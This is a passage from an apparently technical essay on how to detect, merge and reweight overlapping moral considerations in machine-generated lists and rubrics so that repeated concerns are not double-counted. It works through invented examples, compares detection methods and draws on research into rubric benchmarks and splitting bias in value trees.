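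Invented figures show why this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose two requests each find 80% of the overlapping pairs and wrongly flag 10% of the separate pairs, and that their errors are independent. The driving list has six overlapping pairs and 22 separate ones.

| Rule for flagging a pair | Expected overlaps missed (of 6) | Expected separate pairs flagged (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| One request flags it | 1.2 | 2.2 |
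| Either request flags it | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Both requests flag it | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Two requests to the same model will often make the same mistakes, so the real gain from combining them would be smaller.

Removing duplicates didn't improve rubrics, but this is weak evidence about sums of moral considerations. Tkachenko and colleagues also pooled five drafts of each rubric without removing repeats, which increased the average length from 21 criteria to 103. The correlation between the resulting rankings of responses and those from experts' rubrics rose from 0.36 to 0.40. If all five drafts repeat the main points about equally, the repetition has little effect on the ranking, and the extra criteria improve coverage. But a list of moral considerations can repeat one side's concerns far more than the other's.

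Aich and colleagues found that a model can also report faults that aren't there. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 which of eight faults, if any, a rubric contained. It was right 56.7% of the time and identified only 18% of the clean rubrics as clean. Comparing two items is an easier task, so these figures probably understate how well a model would do at that. *Many Voices, One Reward* gives possible bias in this extra judgment as one reason for removing only exact duplicates.

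### Comparing scores instead of texts

Another approach is to check whether two considerations get similar scores across many situations, regardless of how they are worded. Shen and colleagues use a version of this for rubrics, estimating the correlations from responses that nobody has labelled as good or bad. They compare overlapping criteria to two raised blood markers that both indicate inflammation, which a physician should not treat as independent evidence.

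On a moral list, however, separate concerns can also rise and fall together, as honesty and safety did for the car seller. Sorensen and colleagues counted which values appear together in their data. Human life often appears with utilitarianism, partly because people submitted trolley problems, in which killing one person saves several. Deterrence often appears with rehabilitation, although the two tend to support opposing views of punishment. These patterns reflect the situations people submitted as much as the values themselves.

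Kaleido can score any consideration against any situation, so this test is possible, but it takes a lot of computation. Testing eight items on 1,000 situations would need 8,000 relevance scores and 8,000 valence scores. The results are more useful for ruling out exact duplicates than for finding overlaps. If two items often get different scores, the model doesn't treat them as the same, but one may still contain the other.

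Editing one situation gives better evidence because it works like a separating case. Sorensen and colleagues used such edits to show that Kaleido is sensitive to context, but they didn't use them to look for overlaps. In Kaleido's output for "Leticia kisses Marco", consent could count for or against the kiss. When they added that Marco doesn't agree, consent counted against it. When they added instead that he is sick, health became relevant and counted against it.

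The misaddressed letter from the doctor's case could serve as such an edit. If the score for respect falls while the score for autonomy stays the same, the model treats them as at least partly separate. If the scores for autonomy and self-determination rise and fall together over several edits, the model probably uses both terms for the same concern.

An edit can mislead by changing two concerns at once. If the patient is unconscious, withholding the diagnosis doesn't override a choice or spare him distress, so the scores for autonomy and emotional well-being may both fall even though the concerns are separate. The scores may also stay the same when a concern becomes less serious, because valence doesn't measure seriousness. Even a successful test shows only how the model uses two words.

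The next table compares the methods, with costs for a list of eight items.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses or wrongly flags | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Repeats in the same vocabulary | Misses paraphrases and flags opposites that differ by one word | Almost none |
| Embeddings | Many paraphrases | Flags related or opposed items and can't show that "severe pain" contains "pain" | Eight embeddings |
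| Entailment in both directions | Full paraphrases | Misses "pain" within "severe pain" | 56 runs of a small model |
| Entailment in one direction | "Pain" within "severe pain" | Misses partial overlap | The same 56 runs |
| A model's judgment | Paraphrases and "pain" within "severe pain" | Flags distinct items or leaves duplicates, depending on how strict it is | One request for the list, or 28 for the pairs |
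| Correlated scores | Items that the model always scores alike | Flags separate concerns that occur together | 16,000 scores for 1,000 situations |
| Edited situations | Full and partial overlap | Flags separate concerns that one edit changes together | Up to two edits per pair, plus new scores |

The faster methods can select pairs for the slower ones to check. A program could use embeddings to compare all the items across types, then send every pair above a low similarity threshold to a model or a person. The threshold has to be low because a pair that the first step misses never reaches the second.

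### Checking a detector against human labels

To test how well a detector works, people have to label some pairs. These pairs should come from the candidates before filtering, because the only overlaps left afterwards are the ones the filter missed. At least two people should judge each pair, using each item's explanation as well as its name. They can label the pair as the same concern, one concern within another, partial overlap or separate concerns. If they disagree about whether a right adds anything to a value, they should record the disagreement, because it may reflect different moral views rather than carelessness.

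The results should then give two error rates:

- **False merges:** the share of separate pairs that the detector flags as overlapping.
- **Missed overlaps:** the share of overlapping pairs that it fails to flag.

A single accuracy figure would hide the difference. In the driving list, 22 of the 28 pairs are separate, so a detector that never flags anything is 79% accurate but misses all six overlaps.

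The share of similar pairs on a list can also be misleading. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) uses this share to measure redundancy in machine-written rubrics. It would be 21% for the driving list. But it would be only 5% (10 of 190 pairs) for a list of 20 items that states each of ten concerns twice, although every concern counts double. Counting distinct concerns avoids this problem. Even the rubric that *ARCO* uses to illustrate a diverse list has seven criteria but only five themes.

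The size of a detector's errors matters as well as their number. If a detector misses the overlap between autonomy and self-determination in the doctor's case, the sum includes an extra 0.72 against the doctor. If it wrongly treats the whole duty of respect as a repeat, the sum loses only the 0.15 for condescension. A detector that makes few errors can still distort the sum more than one that makes many, if its errors involve the strongest considerations.

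Setting a threshold takes few labels. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* used about 33 human-labelled pairs for each threshold, chosen by a method called probabilistic bisection. The method keeps a running estimate of the boundary between equivalent and distinct claims, selects a pair near it for a person to label, and updates the estimate after each label. Measuring the error rates takes more labels, on pairs not used to set the threshold. If a detector catches all of 33 known overlaps, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9%.

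Most random pairs are easy to tell apart, so the test should also include difficult ones:

| Pair | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "Keeping a promise" and "being true to one's word" | Same concern |
| "Safety" and "right to safety", for fast driving | Same concern, unless the right adds a constraint |
| "Avoiding harm" and "avoiding serious harm" | One within the other |
| "Right to know one's diagnosis" and "right not to know one's diagnosis" | Separate |
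| "Telling the patient his diagnosis" and "making sure he understands it" | Separate |

The last pair follows a rule from Aich and colleagues, who don't count two criteria as redundant just because one depends on the other. Code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but compiling and passing are different achievements. Likewise, a patient can't understand a diagnosis that nobody has told him, but a doctor who tells him in jargon he can't understand has met only one of the two criteria.

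## Merging overlapping considerations

A detector identifies which pairs of considerations overlap, but the sum should include only one score for each concern. To produce those scores, a system has to sort the considerations into groups, name each group and decide how much weight to give it. Any of these choices can change the verdict.

### Sorting items into groups

Similarity is not transitive, since privacy and loyalty can each resemble confidentiality without resembling each other. Suppose a woman tells her brother in confidence that she has stopped taking her heart medicine, and he tells her doctor. A model gives her health a strength of 0.8 as a reason for telling the doctor, and gives privacy 0.5, confidentiality 0.6 and loyalty 0.4 as reasons against.

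A common shortcut compares each new item with one representative of every existing group. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) groups answers with the same meaning this way, starting with the most probable answer, and acknowledges that the method assumes equivalence is transitive. That assumption is reasonable for short factual answers. In the brother's case, suppose a similarity measure gives 0.80 for privacy and confidentiality, 0.75 for confidentiality and loyalty, and 0.40 for privacy and loyalty, and that 0.70 or more counts as a match. The result then depends on the order in which the items are compared. The table assumes that the first item in a group represents it and that the group gets the score of its strongest item.

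| Order of comparison | Groups | Case against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, privacy, loyalty | All three together | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Privacy, confidentiality, loyalty | Privacy with confidentiality; loyalty alone | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Loyalty, confidentiality, privacy | Loyalty with confidentiality; privacy alone | 1.1 | −0.3 |

Telling the doctor is right under one order and wrong under the other two. Kaleido sorts its candidates by relevance, so the order is predictable, but a small change in one relevance score can still swap two candidates.

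Working in batches causes a related problem. *CriterAlign* has its model compare a batch of new criteria with the ones already accepted. The instructions don't ask for comparisons within the batch, so two new criteria that repeat each other could both be accepted unless a later step catches them.

Merging rules that compare all the pairs at once don't depend on the order, but different rules can produce different groups. If a chain of matches is enough to join items, privacy, confidentiality and loyalty all go into one group. If every pair within a group has to match, and the closest pair is joined first, privacy and confidentiality form a group and loyalty stays separate. The looser rule can lose a separate concern, and the stricter one can count a shared part twice.

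Sometimes no grouping is right. Suppose confidentiality matters only because of privacy and loyalty, which contribute 0.35 and 0.25 of its 0.6. The case against telling is then 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the total is −0.1. The correct repair is to delete confidentiality and keep the other two, but a method that starts with confidentiality keeps it and deletes the others. When an item matches two others that don't match each other, it is worth checking by hand, because it may need to be split or removed.

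*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) condenses people's views about how AI should behave into ten principles. It groups the reasons people gave for preferring one answer to another by a similarity threshold rather than k-means, which needs the number of groups in advance. Too many groups would leave duplicates, and too few would force unrelated principles together. Fixing the number in advance is also a problem for a list of moral considerations, since the grouping is supposed to find out how many separate concerns there are.

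Bell and colleagues handled people's general statements of values with a method that keeps each sizeable cluster of opinion represented. They advise against using it for the reasons behind individual preferences, because the themes in those reasons depend on which prompts people happened to see. Similar caution applies to the number of entries about a concern on a machine-written list.

The wording of the question put to a model can matter more than any of this. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of how AI companions describe themselves, tested three wordings on the same 15 pairs of entries. The model merged all 15 pairs when asked whether two entries had the same underlying theme, one pair when told to answer "false" if the subject matter differed, and six when told to judge the disposition that the entries revealed. Human judgment did not provide a firm standard either, since coders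 given a sample of 100 pairs agreed on what was redundant barely more often than chance would predict.

By comparison, the order of the two items within a question seems to matter little. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), reversing the order changed 5 of 180 judgments about whether two hypotheses were equivalent, and three judge models agreed on 96% to 98% of pairs. The judgments are therefore consistent, but models given the same misleading instruction could agree just as often.

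### Choosing the wording

The simplest way to name a group is to keep the name of one member. An earlier method for extracting principles picked a member at random. Bell and colleagues instead had a model summarise the five members closest to the centre of the group, to preserve more of what people had said. Summarising whole groups worked less well because some summaries of large groups became long lists of details.

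The opposite risk with a short list of moral considerations is that a name will be too general. "Treating the patient properly" covers autonomy, self-determination and respect, but it also covers sparing him distress, so a model could score it as a reason for either side.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) uses a stricter test for merging. Each card in the project summarises a value that somebody described in an interview. Two cards can be merged only if a person whose value is on one would feel that the other fully captures what they care about. The cards must also be about equally detailed, and both people must be willing to treat any remaining difference in what someone following each card would attend to as an oversight.

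In the doctor's case, autonomy and self-determination would probably pass this test, but the duty of respect would not. A patient who objects to condescension would not feel that "control over the time he has left" fully captures his complaint. The duty therefore has to be split before merging, as it was in the value tree. A machine-written list has no authors to consult, but a system could show users both items and ask what they would lose if one were removed.

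### Scoring a merged group

Suppose a system merges everything on each side of the doctor's list. Autonomy, self-determination and respect become one opposing group, and emotional well-being and compassion become one supporting group.

| Score for each group | Support | Opposition | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest item | 0.855 | 0.72 | +0.135 | right |
| Mean of the items | 0.6375 | 0.68 | −0.0425 | wrong |

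The groups are the same in both rows, so the verdict depends entirely on the scoring rule. Both totals are much closer to zero than the original −0.765.

Taking only the strongest item is correct if that item contains everything the others contribute, as "severe pain" contains "pain". It counts too little if another item adds something. In the doctor's case, it leaves out the 0.15 for condescension, and adding that back gives −0.015, the same total as the value tree.

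The highest score for a concern also tends to rise with the number of names the concern is listed under, because each extra score is another chance of an overestimate. Suppose a concern has a true strength of 0.70 and each score is equally likely to be 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low. A single score averages 0.70, but the highest of three independent scores averages 0.775. A repeated concern therefore still gets extra weight, although far less than if its scores were added.

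Taking the mean avoids that bias. It makes sense when the items are exact duplicates whose scores differ only through error, as when a surveyor averages several measurements of one wall. When the items differ in strength, taking the mean has the same fault as averaging each side of a list, because adding a weaker item lowers the score.

This also makes the mean easy to manipulate. Suppose somebody adds another reason against the doctor, "being consulted", which is a weak restatement of autonomy with a strength of 0.20. The mean for the opposing group falls from 0.68 to 0.56, the total rises to +0.0775, and the verdict on the doctor changes to "right".

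Either rule should be applied to the contributions, not to relevance and valence separately. Among the opposing items, the highest relevance is 0.90 (autonomy) and the most negative valence is −0.90 (self-determination). Multiplying them gives a strength of 0.81, which is more than any of the three items contributed.

A third option is to write one merged consideration and have the model score it as if it were new. The opposing group might become "the patient's standing as an adult in charge of his own life". The number of original items then doesn't directly affect the score, and the new wording can include the objection to condescension.

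The disadvantage of merging is that the score then depends on a single phrase. Kaleido's relevance score partly measures whether GPT-4 would have listed an item, so a serious concern could score low if it is phrased unusually. Scoring several paraphrases would show how much the wording affects the score.

If the merged consideration includes everything in the original items, it should score at least as high as the strongest of them. No contribution can exceed 1, so the fresh opposing score should be between 0.72 and 1, and the fresh supporting score between 0.855 and 1. The total could then be anywhere from −0.145 to +0.28, so fresh scores could support either verdict. Both means in the table are below these minimums, which is another reason to use the mean only for exact duplicates.

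No published experiment seems to compare these three rules on moral considerations. Until one does, a system could calculate the total under each rule that fits the group and report the case as too close to call if the totals differ in sign.

### Merging only one side

A system has to look for overlap on both sides, whichever merging rule it uses. In the doctor's case, keeping the strongest item gives a total of +0.555 if the system merges only the opposing items and −1.185 if it merges only the supporting ones. This difference of 1.74 is much larger than the difference between keeping the strongest item and using the mean.

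This can happen even when no one intends to favour one side. "Autonomy" and "self-determination" are near-synonyms, while "emotional well-being" and "compassion" look less alike, so a strict threshold might merge only the opposing pair. People checking a list by hand may also look harder for repeats among the reasons they disagree with.

One precaution is to hide the scores from the person or model that forms the groups, so that they can't see how a merge would affect the total. Another is to repeat the calculation with a stricter and a looser threshold. Treating both sides alike can still mean merging more items on one side than on the other. If the patient's distress and the doctor's compassion are separate reasons, both should stay.

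### An experiment in which merging reduced accuracy

The strongest evidence against merging comes from *Many Voices, One Reward*. Its system has one model play five roles (a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist). Each role usually writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria for judging answers to a question and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. The system then pools the criteria and deletes only exact duplicates.

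The researchers also had a model merge criteria that meant the same thing. They tested both versions on RewardBench-2, where a rubric succeeds only if every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and on JudgeBench, where each pair has one correct answer and one with subtle errors. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | RewardBench-2, exact duplicates removed | RewardBench-2, similar criteria merged | JudgeBench, exact duplicates removed | JudgeBench, similar criteria merged |
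|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.2 | 46.2 | 55.1 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2 | 52.7 | 56.9 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.3 | 59.2 | 65.1 | 57.1 |

Merging lowered accuracy for every model, and the paper reports drops of more than 12 points on both benchmarks for two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. These results fit the paper's argument that agreement between roles can signal importance.

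One of the paper's examples shows how repetition might help. A user asks for an analysis of every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange, which is too much for one answer. The five roles produce nine criteria, including one that the answer acknowledges that covering every company is impractical and another that it acknowledges that the request is too broad. Together these two have 6 of the 25 points of weight, or 24%. Merging them and keeping the highest weight would leave 3 of 22, or 14%. The extra weight probably helps, since this is the main thing a good answer has to recognise. But the repetition is useful only because the scale stops at 3, and a scale with higher values could give the merged criterion the same weight explicitly.

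The experiment doesn't show that the loss of repetition caused the drop, because the merging step made other changes too. The researchers told the model to delete both criteria whenever two contradicted each other. They also told it to aim for no more than 20 criteria, although five roles writing three to seven each produce between 15 and 35. To shorten a long list, the model may have had to delete criteria that didn't repeat any others.

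Ties could also explain part of the drop. With yes-or-no criteria and only three possible weights, two answers can easily get the same score, and RewardBench-2 counts a tie as a failure. JudgeBench probably did too, because several reported accuracies are well below the 50% that guessing would achieve. A shorter list produces more ties whether or not the deleted criteria were repeats. Ties would hardly affect a moral scorer, because sums of fractional moral scores rarely come to exactly zero.

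The argument from agreement also depends on the roles being fairly independent, and one model played all five. Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences are logically related, and found that the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) extended the panel to 32 judges, and on simple right-or-wrong errors it was still worth about two. Five roles played by one model are unlikely to be more independent than the judges on these panels.

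Another comparison in *Many Voices, One Reward* suggests that the roles help mainly by adding new criteria. With Qwen2.5-3B, having one general evaluator write criteria five times instead of once raised accuracy by 3.6 points on RewardBench-2 and 4.2 on JudgeBench. Using the five roles raised it by 10.9 and 14.2 points. Five runs of the same evaluator should repeat one another at least as much as five different roles do, so repetition alone can't easily explain the larger gain. Merging would explain much of the drop if it removed some of the new criteria by mistake.

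Ranking answers also differs from judging an action. Good answers tend to meet many criteria at once, so extra weight for one may do little harm. In judging an action, however, extra weight for the patient's autonomy comes at the expense of his emotional well-being. Deleting contradictory items from a moral list would be even worse. If a patient's right to know his diagnosis conflicts with his right not to know it, deleting both would remove the question the doctor has to answer.

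### Other experiments with shorter lists

Results from Shen and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their system filters out overlapping criteria, but it also repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones and discards any that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. With equal weights on all criteria, GPT-4o judged 70.0% of JudgeBench pairs correctly, compared with 66.8% using criteria it had written in one pass. On a set of human preferences, its accuracy rose from 64.7% to 71.2%. But the lists also grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, so better coverage may explain the gains. The researchers didn't report a run without the overlap filter.

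*C3AI* (2025) cut a list of 58 principles for training a model to 15, partly by dropping those that led a model to make much the same choices as others, and also by dropping those that did not fit reliably into any group. The model trained on the short list scored 0.679 on resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards, against 0.580 for the full list, and was slightly less prone to excessive caution. It did marginally worse on refusing harmful requests, at 0.688 against 0.700. A much shorter list can therefore work about as well or better for training, but the selection removed more than overlap, and the study did not add up scores for the principles.

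Tkachenko and colleagues found no consistent benefit from removing duplicates, but they also got better results from shorter lists. Rankings from their refined rubrics, which averaged 32 criteria, had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings from experts' rubrics, compared with 0.40 for the much longer pool of five drafts. This isn't evidence for merging either, because the refinement mainly added missing criteria and removed misleading or shallow ones.

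*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses agreement to select checklist items without giving them extra weight. Several models each write a checklist, and another model keeps the items that most of the checklists support and then removes duplicates, so each item counts once. This answers much of the worry that merging loses the information agreement provides. For moral lists, however, a majority rule could remove a serious consideration that only one model noticed, such as the danger of shock to a patient with a weak heart.

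An experiment to isolate the effect of merging would score three versions of the same list. The first would leave the overlapping items separate. The second would merge them and give each merged item the combined weight of its members. The third would use the same merged items but give each only the highest weight among its members. No version would delete conflicting items or limit the list's length. If accuracy fell only in the third version, the repeated items had been supplying useful weight. If it fell equally in both merged versions, the merging had probably lost content.

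## Reweighting considerations that overlap

Many considerations overlap only in part, but merging requires counting them as either one item or two. Reweighting keeps every consideration on the list and lowers the weights of those that overlap. Autonomy, self-determination and respect could all stay in the doctor's sum, each with less weight, without the need for one phrase that covers all three.

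The original relevance scores can't serve as those lower weights, because the model assigns each one without access to the rest of the list. People who see the whole list could allow for the overlap, but experiments suggest they often don't.

### Splitting bias

Decision analysts use the term "splitting bias" for the extra weight people give a concern when it is divided into parts. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the criteria in value trees with three objectives. Some trees had one criterion for each objective, and others had four, five or six criteria in all, with some objectives divided in more detail than others. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree. This happened with several weighting techniques, though the effect was somewhat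 smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options. The researchers suggest that spelling out a concern makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

In a later experiment reported in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen 1998), people gave one objective about half the weight on average when they compared it whole with another. When they saw it split into four criteria and the other objective into two, its average share rose to 0.64. Equal weights for all six criteria would have given it 0.67, so on average people came close to just counting the criteria.

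That average describes some participants badly. One gave the objective a weight of 0.77 when it was whole and 0.79 when it was split, which is almost no bias. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that group averages tend towards equal weights and can't show how any individual behaves.

Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested for the bias in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system, and tried to prevent it through instruction and training. Most of the university students avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave a concern grew in proportion to the number of parts listed under it. A program that scores each item separately and adds the results has the same bias because of how it computes the total.

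*Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed five experiments on splitting, all of which found that the weights changed. In some, the bias persisted even though the researchers had told people to avoid it. Most of the experiments used students and hypothetical decisions, so the size of the effect in real decisions is less certain than its existence.

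One explanation is that people mostly use numbers to rank criteria. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen argue that this habit, together with the rule that weights must add up to 1, changes a criterion's total weight when it is divided. Suppose somebody gives 20 points to autonomy and 10 to emotional well-being, so autonomy has two thirds of the weight. Autonomy is then split into two items, choosing a treatment and settling one's affairs. If both rank above well-being, the points may be 30, 20 and 10, and autonomy's share rises to five sixths. If both rank below well-being, the points may be 20, 10 and 30, and its share falls to a half. Their experiment found that division can lower a weight as well as raise it.

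Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. If so, an analyst could correct for the insufficient adjustment. Suppose a person's considered view is that autonomy and well-being matter equally, but the list has three autonomy items and one for well-being. Equal weights across the four items would give autonomy 0.75. If the person moves only halfway from there to 0.50, autonomy gets 0.625. An analyst who knows that people move halfway can double 0.625 and subtract 0.75 to recover 0.50. In practice the analyst must estimate how far people move, and Pöyhönen's results suggest that one estimate won't fit everybody.

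The evidence that people favour equal weights is mixed. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* tested five weighting methods on 146 university students choosing a form of transport. It found less of this tendency in two methods based on pairwise comparisons than in methods where people assign points directly. But Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of it in 61 real environmental and energy decisions.

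The basic experiment would be easy to run on a language model. The researcher would ask it to divide 100 points between autonomy and emotional well-being, then in a fresh conversation to divide 100 points among autonomy, self-determination, respect and emotional well-being. If autonomy gets 50 points in the first conversation and the three related items get a total of 75 in the second, the model has divided the points by the number of names. A smaller rise could reflect a separate reason to avoid condescension that comes from respect, so the test should also include a version in which the added items are exact paraphrases of autonomy.

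### Dividing a fixed weight down a tree

The standard remedy is to fix the weight of a concern before dividing it among the items under that concern, as the local weights of a value tree do. The earlier tree for the doctor's case had one item for each part of a concern, but the method also works when a branch has several near-synonyms.

Suppose the patient's control over his life gets a fixed weight of 0.90, and autonomy, self-determination and respect each get a third of it. Their valences are −0.80, −0.90 and −0.80, so they contribute −0.24, −0.27 and −0.24, for a total of −0.75. If a model then adds "personal independence" with a valence of −0.80, each item's weight falls to 0.225 and the total becomes −0.74. In the plain sum, a fourth item like autonomy would have added −0.72 to the total.

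Choosing the 0.90 is difficult, and splitting bias can affect the result again at this step. Marttunen and colleagues explain that people avoid giving a main objective a very high or very low weight, so each item in a small branch gets more weight than each item in a large one. In the 61 real decisions, tree weighting did seem sensitive to unequal branch sizes. Experiments have also found that the same objective gets more weight when it is higher in a tree, perhaps because it is weighed against fewer objectives there.

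Some analysts hide the details until people have weighted the main objectives, so that the number of details can't influence the weights. But people may then not know what a broad objective covers. Marttunen and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the details, which give people a better idea of how much the options differ. For a machine-written list, a compromise would be to describe each main objective in one sentence of similar length, have the model weight the objectives in a separate request, and only then show it the individual items.

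Unlike similarity weighting, a tree also has to put each item on a single branch, which is why the duty of respect had to be split first.

### Dividing by similarity

Similarity weighting gives each pair of items a number between 0 and 1 for how much they have in common. It then divides each item's contribution by the sum of its similarities to all the items on the list, including itself. An item that resembles nothing else has a sum of 1, so its contribution stays the same. Three perfect copies each have a sum of 3, so together they count as one.

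Suppose the three autonomy items have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, the two supporting items have a similarity of 0.3, and items on opposite sides have none. Each autonomy item has a sum of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and each supporting item has 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The total is

−2.04/2.6 + 1.275/1.3 = −0.785 + 0.981 = +0.196

and withholding the diagnosis is "right". Other similarity figures give other verdicts:

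| Within the autonomy group | Within the supporting pair | Between the sides | Opposition | Support | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.785 | +0.981 | +0.196 | right |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1.020 | +0.981 | −0.039 | wrong |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.785 | +0.750 | −0.035 | wrong |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.638 | +0.580 | −0.058 | wrong |

The last row matters in practice because embeddings often give unrelated texts a similarity well above zero. Three opposing items then reduce the weight of each supporting item, while only two supporting items reduce the weight of each opposing one. A system that uses embeddings should therefore subtract this background similarity, or compare only items on the same side.

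The formula for partial overlap, a + b − o, shows what the similarity number s would have to mean. For two items, similarity weighting gives (a + b)/(1 + s), which matches the formula when

s = o/(a + b − o)

so s should be the shared strength divided by the combined strength. Two equally strong items that have half their strength in common should get a similarity of a third. Neither shared words nor embeddings measure this.

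The method does well in the doctor's case if the similarities are of the right kind. Suppose, as before, that autonomy covers all of self-determination and 0.45 of the 0.60 for respect. Autonomy and self-determination then have a similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of 0.45/0.87 = 0.52 to respect. The weighted opposition is 0.867, and the correct figure is 0.87. For three or more items, the match is only approximate. But anyone who already knows the overlaps can subtract them directly. Similarity weighting is mainly useful when a program can produce rough similarities and nobody has time to judge the overlaps, which is also when the total is least reliable.

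For exact copies, the method gives the mean of their scores, so adding a weaker copy lowers the result. The same can happen with items that only partly overlap. If somebody adds "being consulted", the weak restatement of autonomy, with a strength of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.8 to each of the other three items, each item's sum of similarities rises from 2.6 to 3.4. The opposition then falls from 0.785 to 0.659, although the list has gained a reason against the doctor. A cautious system would check whether adding an item ever weakens the side it supports.

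### Weights from correlations

Shen and colleagues reduce weights based on how criteria score actual responses instead of how they are worded. Their theory treats each criterion as casting a vote of +1 or −1 on which of two answers is better. A criterion's edge, μ, measures how strongly its votes lean towards the better answer. A criterion that picks the better answer 80% of the time has an edge of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The part of a vote that the true answer and the edge don't explain is noise. The covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each criterion's noise varies and how much the noise of each pair of criteria varies together.

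If w is the list of weights and the noise behaves the same whichever answer is better, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

exp(−½ × (w′μ)²/(w′Σw))

Here w′μ is the weighted sum of the edges and w′Σw is the variance of the weighted noise. A larger ratio (w′μ)²/(w′Σw) lowers this upper limit on the error. When two criteria share the same errors, those errors add up instead of partly cancelling, which makes the denominator larger, so giving both criteria full weight helps less than it would if they were independent.

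If the edges were known, the best weights would be proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Estimating the edges takes labelled answers, which are usually missing. Shen and colleagues instead use

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) 1

where 1 is a list of ones. This first converts the criteria into uncorrelated combinations, a step called whitening, and then gives the combinations equal weight. The calculation needs the correlations but no labels.

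### Three items with a correlation of 0.8

Suppose three criteria each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ. Each row of Σ then contains a 1 and two entries of ρ, which add up to 1 + 2ρ, so multiplying Σ by a vector of ones gives a vector whose entries are all 1 + 2ρ. Multiplying the vector of ones by Σ^(−1) instead divides each entry by 1 + 2ρ, and multiplying it by Σ^(−1/2) divides each entry by √(1 + 2ρ). At ρ = 0.8, 1 + 2ρ is 2.6, so each weight is 1/√2.6 = 0.62 under the square-root rule and 1/2.6 = 0.38 under the full inverse.

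The table gives the total weight of the three items when an unrelated fourth item has a weight of 1.

| Correlation | Equal weights | Square-root rule, Σ^(−1/2) | Full inverse, Σ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.12 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.86 | 1.15 |
| 1 (the limit for perfect copies) | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The square-root rule removes only part of the repetition. Even perfect copies keep 1.73 times the weight of one item, and nine of them would keep 3 times the weight. (Σ has no inverse when two items are perfect copies, so a program has to merge exact duplicates before using either rule.)

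The paper's appendix supports both columns. It derives the square-root weights and gives the error limit for m criteria that all have the same edge, variance and correlation ρ. By that formula, the m criteria are worth m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent criteria. Three criteria with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth 3/2.6 = 1.15 independent criteria, which is also their total under the full inverse.

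The two rules rest on different assumptions about the edges. The full inverse is the best choice here if all the criteria have equal edges. The square-root rule follows from treating the edges as interchangeable after whitening, so in this example it would be best if each of the three correlated criteria had 1.61 times the edge of the unrelated one. Correlated criteria keep more weight under this rule than under the full inverse because using it in effect amounts to assuming that correlation is a sign of informative criteria.

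For judging answers, the square-root rule does almost as well as the full inverse. If all four criteria have an edge and a variance of 1, the ratio in the error limit is 1.82 with equal weights, 2.05 with the square-root rule and 2.15 with the full inverse, so the square-root rule achieves 95% of the best possible ratio. In a moral sum, however, the repetition that the square-root rule leaves in can change the verdict. With correlations of 0.8 and 0.3 in place of the similarities, the square-root rule gives the doctor's contributions a total of −1.265 + 1.118 = −0.147, or "wrong". The full inverse gives +0.196, or "right", the same as similarity weighting.

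The full inverse has a more serious problem when the correlations are uneven. In the case of the woman who stopped taking her heart medicine, confidentiality resembled both privacy (0.80) and loyalty (0.75), while privacy and loyalty resembled each other less (0.40). The next table uses these figures as correlations. The last row repeats the earlier assumption that confidentiality matters only because of privacy and loyalty, so its correct weight is zero.

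| Method | Privacy | Confidentiality | Loyalty | Case against telling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity weighting | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Square-root rule | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.97 | −0.17 |
| Full inverse | 1.17 | −0.77 | 1.11 | 0.57 | +0.23 |
| Confidentiality removed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The full inverse gives confidentiality a negative weight, so the fact that she spoke in confidence would count in favour of telling her doctor. A negative weight can make sense in prediction, where it cancels noise that two other criteria share, but it is absurd as a moral judgment. The square-root rule comes closest to the right answer here, partly by luck, since the similarity figures were invented. Setting negative weights to zero would fix this example, but the resulting method would no longer be the one the theory recommends.

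### Results for correlation-based weights

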